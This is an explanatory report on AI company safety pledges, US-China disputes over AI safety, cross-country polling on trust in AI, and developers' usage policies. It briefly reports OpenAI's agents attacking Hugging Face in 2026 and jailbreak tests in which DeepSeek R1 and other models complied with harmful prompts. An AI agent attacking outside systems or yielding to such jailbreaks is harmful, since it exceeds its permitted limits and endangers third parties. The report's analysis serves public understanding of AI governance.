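Amodei had proposed that companies slow down together, so the purchases of computing power do not prove he was insincere, as they would if he had promised to stop. A person can sincerely vote for a higher tax without sending the government extra money beforehand. Companies also need computing power to serve their existing customers. Still, the purchases make his proposal weaker evidence of sincerity, because he risked little by asking everyone to slow down at once.

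The companies later took some of the missing steps. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) reports that outside evaluators had begun work inside Anthropic. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra ten days after the Global Times investigation. Kanchwala reports that by December both Amodei and Altman had said their companies had slowed internal development, at what Altman called a real competitive cost. It is easier for outsiders to confirm that evaluators are working at Anthropic than that either company has slowed down.

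Even if Amodei's motives were entirely commercial, the danger could still be real, and Chinese authorities evidently take it seriously. On 14 September, the day of the Foreign Ministry's reply, China published an updated AI safety framework, written by a state standards body under the guidance of the internet regulator. The Straits Times quotes the framework's warning of a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", the process that Amodei fears most. The framework also says that people should watch whether the technology's speed and direction might exceed human control.

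These officials have no financial interest in Anthropic's share price, and they work for a government that Amodei wants to restrain, so their agreement with him about the risk is better evidence than Altman's. But they may have learned of the risk from American companies' publications, so the evidence isn't fully independent. Their agreement also doesn't commit China to slowing down. Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, also warned about AI that weekend, but he was mainly worried about hostile foreigners using it to find weaknesses in Chinese infrastructure.

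The accusation therefore applies to the terms of Amodei's proposal but not to its diagnosis. China could reject the chip controls and still want outside evaluators and incident reports, and to some extent it did. After Xi and Trump met on 24 September, their governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. It is unclear whether either is working, and Kanchwala reports that the two officials concerned do not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at November's Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. In November Amodei applauded the incident hotline but still wanted the United States not to loosen its export controls.

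### What 17 Chinese companies promised

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. DeepSeek was then little known abroad, but a month later its cheap and very capable model, R1, startled American investors. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) compared the text with the commitments companies made in Seoul in May 2024. He found enough similar promises, some in identical language, to think that the Seoul text had directly inspired the Chinese one.

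| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming for severe threats | Included | Included |
| Openness about capabilities and limits | Included | Included |
| Thresholds at which a company must act or stop | The main purpose of the text | Not a focus |
| Security of data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More comprehensive |
| Safety of open-source models | No specific promise | A specific promise |
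| Who announced it | The British and South Korean governments | A think tank under China's industry ministry |

The missing thresholds matter most, because the promise to stop was the strongest one in Seoul. Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggests that Beijing wanted to signal support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies hurt confidence. The line on open-source models, however, addresses a danger that the Seoul text neglects. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and Chinese companies contribute a great deal to this danger.

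Singer thought the state's involvement gave the promises more weight. The industry alliance that organised them had written a pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later informed binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Voluntary commitments in China can therefore shape later laws. As of December 2026, the country had no comprehensive AI law, although the government had said in May that it was speeding up work on one.

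There is little public evidence of how well the 17 companies have kept their promises. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments and publish safety frameworks. MiniMax and 01.AI did join Zhipu as signatories, but none of the three published a framework. DeepSeek released R1 without a detailed safety report. In September 2025 it published safety tests of the model in *Nature* and rated R1's safety as moderate without external controls. This disclosure was late but candid, and it is the kind that the commitments call for.

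### How the West judges Chinese promises

Western governments and analysts have mostly judged Chinese companies by their models and paid little attention to the December pledge. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco, an American networking company, used an automated technique for getting around safeguards to try 50 harmful prompts on R1, and R1 blocked none. That September the US government's AI institute reported that a later version complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common attack, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

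Chinese readers could suspect the institute's motives because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also administers the export controls, and so has an interest in finding Chinese models unsafe. But as with Amodei's warnings, its motive doesn't determine whether it is right. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so laboratories in China and elsewhere can run similar attacks to check the results.

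The choice of models to compare with R1 can still mislead. In Cisco's test, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which also had public weights, failed on 96% of the prompts, and OpenAI's GPT-4o failed on 86%. If R1's failure showed that Chinese companies don't care about safety, Llama's result would show nearly the same about Meta.

The Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, gave DeepSeek and Zhipu failing grades for safety in July 2025. Its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. The institute acknowledged that it was scoring practices such as publishing whistleblowing policies, which are less common in Chinese companies, and that China already regulates AI more tightly. For example, Chinese companies must register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public. But much of that scrutiny concerns political content and does not help prevent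 cyberattacks.

### The same tests for both sides

The Global Times expects a company that warns about AI to slow down, but China does badly by that test too. Chinese standards officials have warned about recursive self-improvement, yet a senior government adviser says that development comes first. Chinese companies also have a worse record than American ones of publishing the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

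The Global Times also treats a safety argument as suspect if it helps the speaker's own industry. But its investigation ends by praising Chinese open-source models and contrasting their openness with American barriers. It says these models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face. Xi has likewise presented China as a pioneer of open-source AI while calling for a framework of AI governance among developing countries. This openness wins users for Chinese companies, so by the newspaper's own reasoning it is marketing. It may also be good for a Kenyan start-up that can't afford Claude, whatever DeepSeek's reasons for giving its models away.

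Amodei's reasoning has a similar weakness. He assumes that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and Amodei admits in the same essay to less severe incidents at Anthropic. Chinese companies may well be less careful, and their lack of safety frameworks is some evidence of that. Even so, the 2026 incidents make it hard to argue that American companies have the problem under control.

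The charge of double standards on distillation is weaker than it looks. The People's Daily complained that American companies distil Chinese models and call it standard practice, but DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that expressly allows this, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors to train models on Claude's answers. American companies would be applying a double standard if they also distilled Chinese models whose owners had forbidden it.

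A fairer test for any proposal is whether its author would accept it with the positions reversed. Suppose China led by seven months, and a Chinese chief executive offered to slow down provided that other countries denied the United States advanced chips until the Chinese lead had doubled. Hardly anyone in Washington would call that a safety plan. Beijing does control the rare earths that American industry needs for high-tech products such as drones and guided missiles. American officials did not see an invitation to cooperate when Xi used that control, as NDTV reports, to make Trump retreat on tariffs.

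Outside evaluators and incident reports, which the Finnish and Norwegian appeal also calls for, pass this test much more easily because each side would have to provide what it asked of the other. Gong wants the United States and China to start by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other.

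## What publics in different countries think of company promises

The editors in Beijing who attacked Amodei's proposal had at least read it. Most people in any country have read none of the companies' promises, so their opinions of the companies probably come from using the products, following the news and having feelings about the United States. Pollsters have asked a great many of these people about AI, and newspapers usually report the answers as "trust in AI". That phrase can mean at least four things:

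- trust in AI systems, meaning that people think the products work and are safe to rely on;
- trust in the companies, meaning that people expect them to behave well;
- trust in a government to regulate AI;
- belief in a particular promise, meaning that people expect a company to do the specific thing it said it would do.

People's opinion of an AI company's pledges can differ from their opinion of its products, the company itself, or government regulation. A nurse in Manchester might use ChatGPT every day, have a low opinion of OpenAI, trust Parliament to write a decent law, and never have heard of the Seoul commitments. Pollsters hardly ever ask about pledges, and none of the multi-country surveys discussed below named one and asked people whether they believed it.

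The survey questions closest to this topic were put only to Americans. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) describes a survey of 1,048 adults by the polling company Morning Consult on 6 May 2026. Only 13% agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do, and 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks. A third said that the companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns. Even the most popular favourable statement, that the companies make information easier to find, got only 31%, though this was more than twice the share who thought the companies sincere about limiting harm.

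Morning Consult's American figures from the same spring also show how much people's answers depend on the question. Net trust is the share of people who trust something minus the share who don't.

| What Americans judged | Net trust |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, to do the right thing | +18 |
| OpenAI, to do the right thing | +9 |
| AI companies, to use AI responsibly | −14 |
| The federal government, to use AI responsibly | −28 |

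A journalist could use this table to report either that Americans trust AI or that they don't, because their trust depends on what they are asked about. They trust ChatGPT more than OpenAI, and they trust both more than "AI companies" in general.

About 44% of Americans gave no opinion of OpenAI, and 73% gave none of Anthropic, the company best known among specialists for its safety promises. If those promises have won Anthropic a reputation, it must be mostly among officials, recruits and business customers. This makes it harder to argue that virtue-washing misleads the general public, because people can't be taken in by a promise from a company they have no opinion about.

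### What people in other countries told pollsters

The best evidence on regulators comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports Pew's surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and of 3,605 Americans in March. Pew interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, mostly rich ones, and in person in ten others. In Australia, it surveyed a randomly recruited panel.

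Pew asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". In the median country, 55% had a lot of trust or some trust in their own country, 53% in the EU, 37% in the United States and 27% in China. The American figure matters most for company pledges because American authorities are best placed to make most of these companies keep them. In most of Europe, and in Canada and Australia, more people distrusted the United States as a regulator of AI than trusted it.

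The widest survey on companies is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the researchers asked 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about a thousand in each, how much confidence they had in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's best interests. In the 17 emerging economies, 84% had moderate or high confidence, compared with 64% in the 30 advanced ones.

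These figures make the companies look more trusted than they are, because they include "moderate" confidence, which isn't very much. If only high confidence counts, the figures fall to 55% and 30%. The question also listed Huawei and Tencent as examples alongside Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so the more than 90% of Chinese respondents who had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies may well have been thinking of Tencent.

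Laughlin has more recent figures on one American product. Morning Consult tracks trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries, and its results through the end of April 2026 range from +80 in Nigeria to +3 in Canada.

In 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 23,000 people in 30 countries, and just under half agreed that companies that use AI will protect their personal data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) tracks responses to this statement over time. The statement is probably the closest an international survey comes to measuring trust in a company promise, since the White House commitments included protecting privacy. But it also covers banks and supermarkets that use AI, so the responses don't show what people think of OpenAI or Google in particular.

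The next table compares several countries. The first two columns of figures come from Pew, the third from Morning Consult, and the last from the Melbourne survey, which asked people in four ways whether current laws and safeguards on AI are good enough.

| Country | Trust own country to regulate AI | Trust the US to regulate AI | Net trust in ChatGPT | Think current safeguards are adequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
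| China | not asked | not asked | not asked | 69% |
| India | 89% | 64% | +73 | 73% |
| Indonesia | 74% | 54% | +55 | not asked |
| Nigeria | 46% | 79% | +80 | 70% |
| Brazil | 36% | 35% | +56 | 54% |
| Germany | 70% | 33% | +22 | 33% |
| France | 47% | 21% | +20 | 32% |
| UK | 57% | 37% | +11 | 33% |
| Canada | 64% | 33% | +3 | 27% |
| Australia | 65% | 30% | +7 | 30% |
| Japan | 41% | 41% | +21 | 23% |
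| United States | 44% | 44% | +18 | 29% |

People in countries such as China, India and Indonesia tend to trust AI products and companies more than people in Europe and the English-speaking world do, but trust in regulators follows this pattern much less closely. Canadians and Australians trust their own countries to regulate AI about as much as South Africans do (64%), but have very little trust in ChatGPT. Brazilians like ChatGPT but doubt their country's ability to regulate AI. In Germany, 70% trust their country to regulate AI, though only 33% think the present rules are adequate. These answers may be consistent, because most of the EU's AI Act had not yet taken effect at the time, and Germans may have expected their government to do better than it had so far.

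These surveys all predate the events that have since dominated the news. The latest ended in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and more than four months before the companies signed the Joint Commitment.

### Why trust differs between countries

**Income.** People in emerging economies trust AI systems more than people in advanced ones, by 57% to 39% in the Melbourne survey. Within countries, however, richer people are more trusting. Gillespie and colleagues found high earners about twice as likely as low earners to trust AI. In the United States, people earning over $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11 for using AI responsibly, while those earning under $50,000 gave them −22.

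So a country's wealth must be a proxy for something else, possibly how much people expect to gain from AI. A free chatbot that can explain a medical test result is worth more to somebody who lives a day's travel from a doctor. The Melbourne team found that people who expect more benefits from AI trust it more, although this was only the second-strongest link they measured.

Trust in AI was most strongly linked to a combination of two beliefs, that existing laws and safeguards are sufficient and that institutions such as governments, universities and technology companies will use AI in the public interest. In the study's statistical model, this combination had a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for worry about risks. If the weights reflect causes, a company that wants people to trust AI would do better to support a law people believe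 in than to reassure them about the risks.

The links between people's trust in AI, the law and Google may not be causal. The researchers asked each person all the questions at the same time, and they warn against inferring cause from the results. A cheerful person may trust all three because of their temperament. Also, 83% of respondents weren't aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, so few of those who called the law adequate can have been judging the law itself.

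General trust in institutions varies widely between countries. The public relations firm Edelman, which surveys 28 countries every year, averages people's trust in business, government, media and non-governmental organisations. In its January 2025 barometer, China scored 77, Indonesia 76 and India 75, against 47 for the United States, 43 for Britain, 41 for Germany and 37 for Japan. Countries rank in a similar order on trust in ChatGPT. The match with trust in regulators is weaker, since Germans are among the least trusting publics in Edelman's survey but among the most confident in their own country as a regulator in Pew's.

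Regular use of AI is also more common in emerging economies (80%) than in advanced ones (58%), which might mean that people come to trust AI by using it. The evidence over time is mixed. In 17 countries that the Melbourne team surveyed in both late 2022 and late 2024, use at work rose sharply, but trust fell in most. In Brazil, the share of people worried about AI rose from half to three quarters. Americans' use of chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, but their average trust in the leading AI brands peaked in October 2025 and then declined. In Japan, however, Laughlin reports that trust rose along with use.

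People who already trust a product are more likely to try it, which would produce the pattern between countries even if using AI changed nobody's mind.

Laughlin notes that the American decline began during a run of bad headlines about layoffs, deepfakes and chatbots' effects on mental health. He also finds the distrust concentrated in four English-speaking countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia), where ChatGPT's average score is about 30 points lower than elsewhere. These countries share a good deal of news, so press coverage may help explain the distrust.

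However, Sweden and the Netherlands score about the same as Britain, and Nigeria, where English is the official language, scores highest. None of these surveys measured what people had read or watched, so the idea remains untested.

**Feelings about America** get less attention than the other four explanations but have at least as much evidence behind them. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) shows that in every foreign country surveyed, people who like the United States are more likely to trust it to regulate AI, though very few respondents can have had American AI policy in mind. In Turkey, 57% of those with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable one. In Australia, 53% of those on the political right trusted it, compared with 15% on the left.

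Feelings about the United States may also affect how people see American AI products. Across the 20 foreign countries that both Pew and Morning Consult surveyed, the correlation between trust in the United States as a regulator and net trust in ChatGPT is about 0.7, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between net trust in ChatGPT and trust in one's own country is close to zero. Without Nigeria and India, which are very positive about both America and ChatGPT, the first correlation drops to about 0.4. Twenty countries is also a small sample, and the two surveys were a year apart.

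If the relationship is real, how much people in a country initially trust an American company's promise depends on how they view the United States at the time. For example, a tariff dispute outside Google's control could make people in Toronto less likely to believe its safety report.

### How much of the difference is real

Poll results are harder to compare between countries than between groups within one country, because pollsters may reach different kinds of people in each country and the same words may not mean quite the same thing.

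The Melbourne survey was online. In India, 87% of its respondents had a university degree, as did 78% in Nigeria and 76% in China, although most adults in these countries don't have one. The Chinese, Egyptian and Nigerian samples were also more urban than the population. University-educated people trust AI more, so the survey probably overstates trust in AI in these countries.

Gillespie and colleagues controlled for age and education, and the differences between countries remained. This is partly reassuring, but only about 8% of the Indian respondents, some 80 people, had no education beyond secondary school. They had all joined an online research panel, so they may have little in common with a farmer who has never used the internet.

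Pew avoided this problem by sending interviewers to people's homes, but its results have another one. In India, 35% of people said they had heard nothing at all about AI, and 19% didn't answer the question, yet 89% said they trusted India to regulate it. At least 43% must therefore have said they trusted India to regulate AI despite having heard nothing about it or not saying whether they had. They were presumably expressing a general trust in their country.

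According to Apeejay News' *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly*, Ipsos found 24 points less trust among Indians than Pew did in the same year. This may be partly because Ipsos's Indian sample is more urban and better educated than the population.

But the gap also appears in the United States, where sampling is much less of a problem. Ipsos (2025) found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, and Pew found that 44% trusted "the United States" to do it effectively. People may well be more willing to say they trust their country than their government. Anyone who quotes one of these figures as public support for a regulator should check whether the pollster asked about the country or the government.

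**Translation.** The Melbourne team had one translator put each question into the local language and another put it back into English. This catches plain mistakes but is less good at catching subtle differences in meaning. French, for instance, uses *réglementation* for binding rules and *régulation* for steering a system more generally. A French respondent could reasonably count a company's voluntary code as *régulation* but not *réglementation*, and both words come back into English as "regulation".

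In some cultures, people are more inclined to agree with whatever statement a survey puts to them. The Melbourne survey relied heavily on asking people whether they agreed with statements. In the United Arab Emirates, 57% agreed that AI regulation is needed, and a majority also agreed that there is already too much of it. One person can hold both views, but it's slightly odd for so many people to do so.

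A habit of agreeing with survey statements can't explain everything. India was the only country surveyed where less than half the public (48%) said regulation is needed, which would not have happened if Indians agreed with every statement. In Pew's survey, over 70% of Nigerians trusted each of the United States, China and the EU, but only 46% trusted Nigeria. Pew also offered a scale from "a lot of trust" to "no trust at all", so respondents were less able to simply say yes.

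**Fear of criticising the state.** People in an authoritarian country may not tell a stranger that the government's laws are inadequate. Political scientists estimate people's real views with a list experiment. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, see a list of harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as that they have confidence in the national government. Nobody reveals which statements they agree with, but the difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of the share who agree with the sensitive one.

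Robinson and Tannenberg used this method in an online survey in China, published in 2019, and found support for the regime about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. If Chinese answers about AI law were inflated by as much, the share who call their safeguards adequate would fall from 69% to 44%, which is still higher than in Germany, Britain or the United States. The inflation may be smaller, because praise for AI law is probably less politically sensitive than praise for the government as a whole.

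China is also missing from Pew's survey and from Morning Consult's ranking of ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer there. Confident claims about how much the Chinese trust AI therefore rest mainly on online surveys of people in cities.

### Whether a pledge weakens the demand for law

Even a pledge that the public doesn't believe can benefit a company if hearing about it reduces people's support for a law. Researchers have tested this effect experimentally, though on environmental issues rather than AI.

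In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019), the political scientists Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments to see how voters, activists and government officials reacted when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

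Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) ran survey experiments in Switzerland, where people were debating whether to make Swiss companies legally responsible for harm they do in other countries. They found that companies' voluntary initiatives can reduce public pressure for such laws.

A third set of experiments, reported in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019), suggests a remedy. People supported a carbon tax less when they could also choose a "nudge" that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. Telling them how little it would achieve helped to restore support for the tax. Although pledges differ from nudges, critics who publish a company's compliance score may have a similar effect on support for regulation.

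No well-known experiment has tested an AI pledge in this way, and the environmental results could hold more strongly or more weakly for AI. The Joint Commitment has the feature that mattered most to Malhotra and his colleagues, since nearly all the leading American developers signed it. The public also finds AI harder to judge than pollution. A factory that promises to halve its emissions can publish a number, but people have to take an AI company's word that its controls are "robust", which could make them easier to reassure or more suspicious.

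The biggest difference is that in an experiment, the researcher tells participants about the programme. Outside the laboratory, a pledge can't reduce people's support for a law unless they know about it. Five people in six don't know of any AI law or policy in their own country, so probably few could describe what Google promised in Seoul.

The Melbourne team asked people in 17 countries whether AI regulation is needed, first in late 2022, before any of the main pledges, and again two years later, after the White House and Seoul commitments. Both times, 71% said yes. Worry about AI grew over the same period, which might have raised demand for rules and hidden a small drop caused by the pledges. But the pledges evidently didn't cause support for regulation to collapse.

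Most publics would still favour regulation even if the pledges had a fairly large effect on their views. If everybody learned about the pledges and support for regulation fell by ten percentage points in every country (an invented figure, chosen to be on the high side), more than half of people would still think regulation necessary in 42 of the 47 countries, based on the Melbourne survey's figures.

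Most people also don't seem to regard self-regulation and law as alternatives. In the same survey, 65% agreed that the companies that develop or use AI should regulate it, 69% wanted their government or existing regulators to do it, 71% wanted government and industry to do it together, and 76% wanted international law. Respondents could agree with every option, and many did, so the 65% alone doesn't show a preference for voluntary commitments over law. International law had majority support in all 47 countries, ranging from 60% to 86%.

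Respondents also said what would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Laws or policies governing its use would help for 84%, and the right to keep their own data out of it for 86%. Assurance by an independent third party came last of the eight options, at 74%. An outside auditor is the most demanding part of the Joint Commitment, and most people do value one, but apparently not as much as a law. (KPMG, which sells this kind of assurance and helped to pay for the survey, can't have been hoping for that result.)

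A proper test on AI would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell one group about the Joint Commitment, tell a second group about it and about how companies had scored on the 2023 pledge, and tell a third group nothing, then ask everyone whether the government should make outside audits compulsory. To reliably detect a fall in support from 70% to 65%, they would need about 1,400 people in each group, making the total sample only a few times the size of an ordinary national poll. It would be important to include the United States, because a drop in support could do the most damage there. If Americans react to a pledge as the Swiss did, Congress will feel less pressure to pass a law that would also protect people in other countries, whatever those people think of the pledge.

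Officials may be easier to reassure than the public because they hear about companies' pledges, and only a few officials are needed to stop an AI law.

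## Which uses of AI are acceptable, and who decides

Under the 2023 White House pledge, companies agreed to publish the appropriate and inappropriate uses of their models, but they did not agree on which uses belonged in each category. Each company decides that for itself and applies its decision to customers worldwide. Anthropic, for example, forbids using its models to pick faces out of a street crowd, a practice that is routine for the police in London. A promise to prevent misuse therefore can't be neutral, because someone first has to decide which uses of AI are proper.

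Companies record these decisions in a usage policy, a list of what customers may and may not do with their models. They also train the models to refuse some requests. A customer who ignores the policy may be able to keep using the model until the company notices and closes the account. A trained refusal is harder to get around, but it also blocks people with a good reason to ask.

### What three developers allow

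The two American policies compared here are Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), whose latest version took effect on 20 November. In China, DeepSeek (2026) puts its rules in its terms of use, which it also publishes in English.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Bans tracking people without their consent, facial recognition and predictive policing | Bans live biometric identification in public places; police and intelligence work needs OpenAI's approval | No specific rule |
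| Weapons | Bans designing weapons and operating their targeting | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons | No specific rule |
| Political content | Bans deception, fake accounts and voter suppression, but not open campaigning | Bans campaigning and lobbying | No specific rule on elections; bans spreading false information |
| Companionship | Bans erotic chat; chatbots for the public must disclose that they are AI | Bans sexual roleplay involving minors, with no general ban on sexual content for adults | Bans sexual chatbots and any persona under 18 |

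The gaps in DeepSeek's column are smaller than they look, since its terms forbid anything illegal and any "dangerous" purpose that could seriously harm people's health, society or the economy. Asking it for help with a bomb would break the terms, but lawful police tracking probably wouldn't, and Chinese law lets the police track people extensively. The terms cover only DeepSeek's own service, and anyone can download the weights of its R1 model under a licence that lists no forbidden uses.

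National culture explains fewer of the differences in the table than one might expect. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in the same city, but on erotic chatbots Anthropic is closer to DeepSeek than to OpenAI. The two companies also have different rules on political uses. Anthropic used to ban all lobbying and campaign material. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that users found this got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing, so the company narrowed the ban to deception, disruption and the targeting of voters. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* still rules out producing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A candidate for mayor of São Paulo may therefore mass-produce campaign leaflets with Claude but not with ChatGPT.

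Some of Anthropic's rules are the same in every country, while others depend on local law. Anthropic treats everyone under 18 as a child "regardless of jurisdiction", and it bans using Claude to discriminate on the basis of caste, among other grounds. It also forbids users to break the law where they live, which has odd results in countries with harsh speech laws. In Thailand, insulting the king can bring up to 15 years in prison, so a Thai user who asks Claude to help write such an insult breaks Anthropic's policy. A Thai official who asks Claude to find insults to the king so that the government can censor them also breaks the policy.

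### Rules built into the models

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI has a similar one called the Model Spec. Chinese developers have less freedom to write their own. *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by the campaign group Human Rights in China, explains that the law makes companies train their models in "core socialist values", and that keyword filters block answers on topics such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the treatment of the Uyghurs. Anthropic forbids companies from using Claude to decide what to block on the government's behalf, even to comply with Chinese law.

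American models also reflect the opinions of some societies more than others, though nobody required this. In 2023, Anthropic researchers led by Esin Durmus gave one of the company's models 2,556 questions from two international opinion surveys and compared its answers with those of people in each country. By default, the answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers told the model to answer as somebody from a particular country would, its answers moved towards that country's opinions but sometimes relied on stereotypes. Asking the questions in another language didn't reliably bring the answers closer to the opinions of that language's speakers. A company can therefore write a usage policy that is fair to every country and still sell a model whose answers mostly reflect Western opinions.

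### Where the law has already decided

The European Union prohibits some uses of AI by law, so companies have little say over them. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned social scoring, untargeted scraping of pictures to build facial recognition databases, guessing people's emotions at work or school, and predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile of them. With some exceptions, it also bans police from using faces or other biometric data to identify people in public places in real time. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* lists the exceptions for customers: searching for missing people and victims of trafficking, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and identifying suspects in certain crimes.

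OpenAI's worldwide usage policy has nearly the same list, in places almost word for word. For example, both allow emotion recognition at work or school for medical or safety reasons. This gives people in Lagos and Lima some of the protection that European legislators voted for, at least against uses by OpenAI's customers, although their own legislatures never discussed it.

But OpenAI left out the exceptions for the police. Its policy bans live identification in public places but lets the company make exceptions for partners it approves. A French police force looking for a kidnapped child may be legally allowed to use live identification and still need OpenAI's permission. It's hard to see why OpenAI should make the final decision when an elected parliament has already considered that exact case.

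The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to military, defence or national security uses. For these, Europeans depend on other laws and on what the companies have agreed with their government customers.

### What people in different countries find acceptable

Public acceptance of facial recognition differs between countries. In *Between security and convenience*, Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel (2021) compared the views of internet users in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They surveyed about 6,500 people, according to *The End of Anonymity*, a Freie Universität Berlin article about the research. In China 67% accepted or welcomed the technology, compared with 47% in the United States and 38% in Germany. The United Kingdom also fell between China and Germany.

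That is a wide gap, but people also disagree a great deal within each country. If one counts everyone who didn't accept the technology as opposed to it, a German and a Chinese respondent picked at random have a 46% chance of agreeing, compared with 53% for two Germans. Two people from the same country are therefore only slightly more likely to agree than two people from different countries.

Approval also depends on who is using the technology. Approval of official use in public was again highest in China, but it was now lowest among Americans as well as Germans. Americans may object less to facial recognition than to the government having it. A rule that treats unlocking a phone and watching a crowd as the same use would not reflect this difference. *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (Kostka, 2023) extends the comparison to contact-tracing apps and social credit.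 It focuses on the people who object, which is a useful reminder that people within a society disagree about surveillance.

In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), Xiao Ge and colleagues compared the preferences of European Americans, African Americans and Chinese people. Chinese respondents placed less importance than European Americans on controlling AI and more on feeling connected to it. African Americans resembled each of the other groups in some ways, so preferences also differed among Americans. The researchers call their findings preliminary. If they hold up, the emphasis on human control in many safety promises may partly reflect a European American view of what AI should be like. Control would still be just as important for a model that can hack into a hospital, because an attack would endanger patients regardless of how connected they felt to the AI.

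*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the newest evidence on companionship. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Ratings varied widely by country. According to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais*, 45% of the young Australians who used AI as a companion rated the experience highly, compared with 12% of the Poles.

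After adjustment for other factors, young people who used AI as a companion had about 70% higher odds of being very lonely than those who didn't. If 20% of the others were very lonely (an invented figure), about 30% of the companion users would be. A regulator could cite this as a reason to restrict companion chatbots, but the study can't show whether lonely people turn to chatbots or chatbots make people lonely.

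Gallup's survey is also weaker evidence about national cultures than its size suggests. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) notes that Gallup surveyed people online in 14 of the countries, without selecting them at random. It interviewed representative samples, face to face, only in Kenya and South Africa. Gallup also measured young people's behavior rather than their approval, and many people use things they think a company shouldn't sell to teenagers.

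Age may matter as much as nationality here, and young people in different countries may well have more in common on this subject with each other than with older people in their own country. Newsday reports an Elon University survey in which almost 40% of American adults under 50 had used AI for personal, emotional or social questions, more than double the share among older adults. Use was about the same across race, gender and education.

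Publics agree more about weapons. In a 28-country Ipsos poll, run around the start of 2021 for campaigners against "killer robots", 61% opposed weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention, and 21% supported them. India was the main exception. Governments are less united, but in December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that set up further talks on such weapons.

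### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic asked for a contract that ruled out fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Intercept (2026) reports that the negotiations collapsed over these two points, and that President Trump then ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's tools within six months.

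OpenAI took the contract, and its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Pentagon) claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. Many users were unconvinced. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, cites early reports that people uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often after the announcement. Sam Altman admitted that the first version of the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added a clause that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals".

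Both sides had a point. The Pentagon answers to an elected president and to Congress, while Dario Amodei holds no elected office, so a general can reasonably object to a supplier that wants to decide which lawful orders its product will help carry out. But surveillance law was written before machines could read everybody's messages, so a use can be lawful only because legislators never imagined it. The president and Congress also don't answer to the people in other countries on whom the Pentagon would use the model.

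The two limits affect those people very differently. The United States does nearly all its fighting abroad, so a limit on autonomous weapons mostly protects foreigners, though Anthropic may also have been thinking of American soldiers. This protection may be temporary, because Amodei's main reason for the limit was that current models are not reliable enough to choose targets, and he accepted that national defence might one day require fully autonomous weapons.

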